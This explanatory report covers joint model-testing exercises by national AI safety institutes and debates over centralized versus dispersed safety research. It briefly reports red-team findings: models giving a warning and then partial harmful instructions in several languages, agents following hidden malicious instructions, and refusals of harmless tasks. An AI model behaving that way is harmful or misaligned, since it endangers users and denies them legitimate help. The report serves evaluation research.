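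The members have published three joint testing exercises, and the earliest is the best evidence that separate AI labs can catch each other's mistakes. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same school math problems, and the model's scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared code and records and found that the gap came from how their software read the model's answers and how long it allowed them to be. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8. Singapore might never have noticed the problem if it had worked alone.

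The gap was even wider on a reading test, from 73.3 for Britain to 82.7 for the United States. The difference arose because the American team had spent more time improving its instructions to the model, not because anyone had made a mistake. Someone who saw only one of these scores could easily have mistaken it for a fixed property of the model.

The next exercise, in 2025, benefited more from specialization. The members translated over 6,000 prompts to test two open-weight models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran all the tests, Japan and Australia repeated some of them, and native speakers judged the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part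 of the harmful instructions anyway. A lab with only English speakers would probably have missed this.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email and web search. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the work on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of the fraud and leak tasks and the other in about 23 percent. These low rates overstate the danger, because a model also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it.

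The Canadian team found an example of how the scores could be misleading. Both models resisted malicious instructions hidden in a harmless task better in Farsi than in English. But the models also used tools badly in Farsi, so the team concluded that they were less able to carry out the instructions rather than more careful. The researchers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.

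Other findings were about the tests themselves. AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15 to 41 percent of the fraud and leak tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In the hacking tests, which the British, Australian and EU teams ran, four of ten attempts at one task failed because it referred to a file that did not exist. Findings like these help every lab that runs such tests, but they provide little information about the newest models because the exercise used only a few older ones.

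### Who can work alone

The network's ten members are not ten independent labs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise and judged answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income does not fully explain which institutes ran the models. Either country may have preferred its role, and the published documents may leave out some of its work.

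A lab that writes tests for a partner to run can't easily continue if the partner stops. The calculation of silenced sites should therefore count only members with their own computing power, staff and access to models. Adan and colleagues also reviewed 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two, in Uganda and South Africa, controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them. The South African team used university computers and some rented cloud time, so independence does not always require a large budget.

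The United States helped lead the network's 2024 exercise but did not take part in the third, which the other nine members completed without it. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise, so more than a year has passed without a new one. The members have continued to meet and publish advice, including a list of agreed testing practices that NIST announced in the United States in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

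The members have been slow to agree. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first full guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That was 20 months after the network began. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), covers only existing tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out some of the hardest and most important testing: tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how much a model helps its users. UK AISI alone published more than 60 posts in the same 20 months, listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*, although many were announcements rather than research.

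The members also depend on the same few American companies. In September 2026, one request from the White House kept new models from the British institute, and it could have kept them from every other foreign member too. Ten governments with separate budgets can therefore still share the large risk of losing access to new models. The joint exercises partly avoided this risk by using mostly open-weight models.

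### Agreements between pairs of countries

Two governments can often agree faster than ten, and several members of the network have made bilateral arrangements. In May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum to share information and do joint research on testing and managing risks, according to the Australian Government. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that the memorandum also provides for staff exchanges. The Australian Government has also announced a similar memorandum with Canada. Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated testing, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

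These agreements can lead to real work, as when an April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States led to their two joint tests later that year. But it did not prevent the American request of September 2026. A memorandum is usually a statement of intent that either side can ignore when its priorities change.

The number of separate agreements needed also grows quickly with membership. Ten members would need 45 to connect every pair, while a single treaty could connect them all. Such a treaty looks distant. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission backed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, but Stanciuc reported that the United States, Britain, France and Japan did not sign, so the network's own members are divided on the question. In November, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*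 (2026) stated that no country, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. This supports cooperation, but it does not favor any particular kind of lab.

### India and Europe

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025 with a "hub and spoke" design. A central office connected to the technology ministry sets priorities and pays for projects, and universities and other partners do the research. This avoids building a new laboratory and lets researchers stay where they are. If the central office closed, the universities could keep working on other grants, but most of their joint program would probably end because one government pays for all of it.

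The safety budget may matter more than the network's design. When India approved its national AI program in 2024, it assigned about 0.2 percent of the money to safe and trusted AI. India also does not belong to the international network, even though the members tested models in Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which the AI judges were least accurate.

European governments and universities have more experience with dispersed research. ELLIS, an association of machine-learning researchers founded in 2018, connects research groups in many countries, and its doctoral students usually have supervisors in two of them. ELSA, one of the EU's nine Networks of Excellence, studies safe and secure AI and began with 26 partners. The nine networks received roughly €100 million in total. If ELSA received an average share, each partner would have about €430,000 for the whole project. That could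 pay for a few doctoral students, but not for a large computing cluster or a permanent testing team.

### One large site or many small ones

The Centre for Future Generations thinks European AI research is too scattered. It argues that good researchers leave for California, London or Beijing because money and computing power are concentrated there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind succeeded by bringing together strong researchers and huge numbers of chips, and even China's DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, needed very large investments. A central site would also make dangerous research easier to protect.

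Max Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, estimate that a competitive European institution would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses with fast connections between them. Even spread across several campuses, it would still be one organization with one head. They also warn that the EU often delivers infrastructure late, and that the project would need a leader who can keep the support of many governments.

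The companies' success is good evidence about how to train a frontier model but weaker evidence about how to produce safety research, much of which needs far fewer chips. The counts of conference papers also suggest that small groups outside the main safety organizations can contribute a lot.

Supporters of building from the bottom up worry that a government that creates one large program now might commit most of the field to the wrong goal, because researchers don't yet agree on the central problem of AI safety. They would begin with small collaborations between AI researchers and people from fields such as physics, neuroscience or economics. The groups that found common problems could then ask governments for shared machines, much as European physicists did before CERN. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge and popularized the term "big science" in 1961, worried that large projects would lead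 scientists to spend money instead of thinking.

Whether to divide the work depends partly on how much each idea costs to test. Suppose five approaches look equally promising and only one will work. A central lab that funds only one has a 20 percent chance of choosing correctly. Five labs that each take a different approach are certain to include the right one, but with only a fifth of the money behind it. They will succeed if that is enough and fail if the approach needs the whole budget. A central lab could also try all five, but its director would have to keep funding four that he or she might not believe in.

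If the network grows from small groups, academics may choose questions that their fields reward but that matter little for safety, which would lower the safety share. Growing this way may also take many years, and CERN's founders had the advantage of already agreeing on the machine they wanted.

The Centre for Future Generations' plan combines a central hub with outside teams, a compromise that fits the evidence from CERN and the genome project quite well. But the same institution would pay both the hub and the outside teams, so one budget cut could stop them all. The plan would give the protection in the five-site example only if at least some of the outside teams had their own funders and computing power, and the right to publish without the hub's permission.
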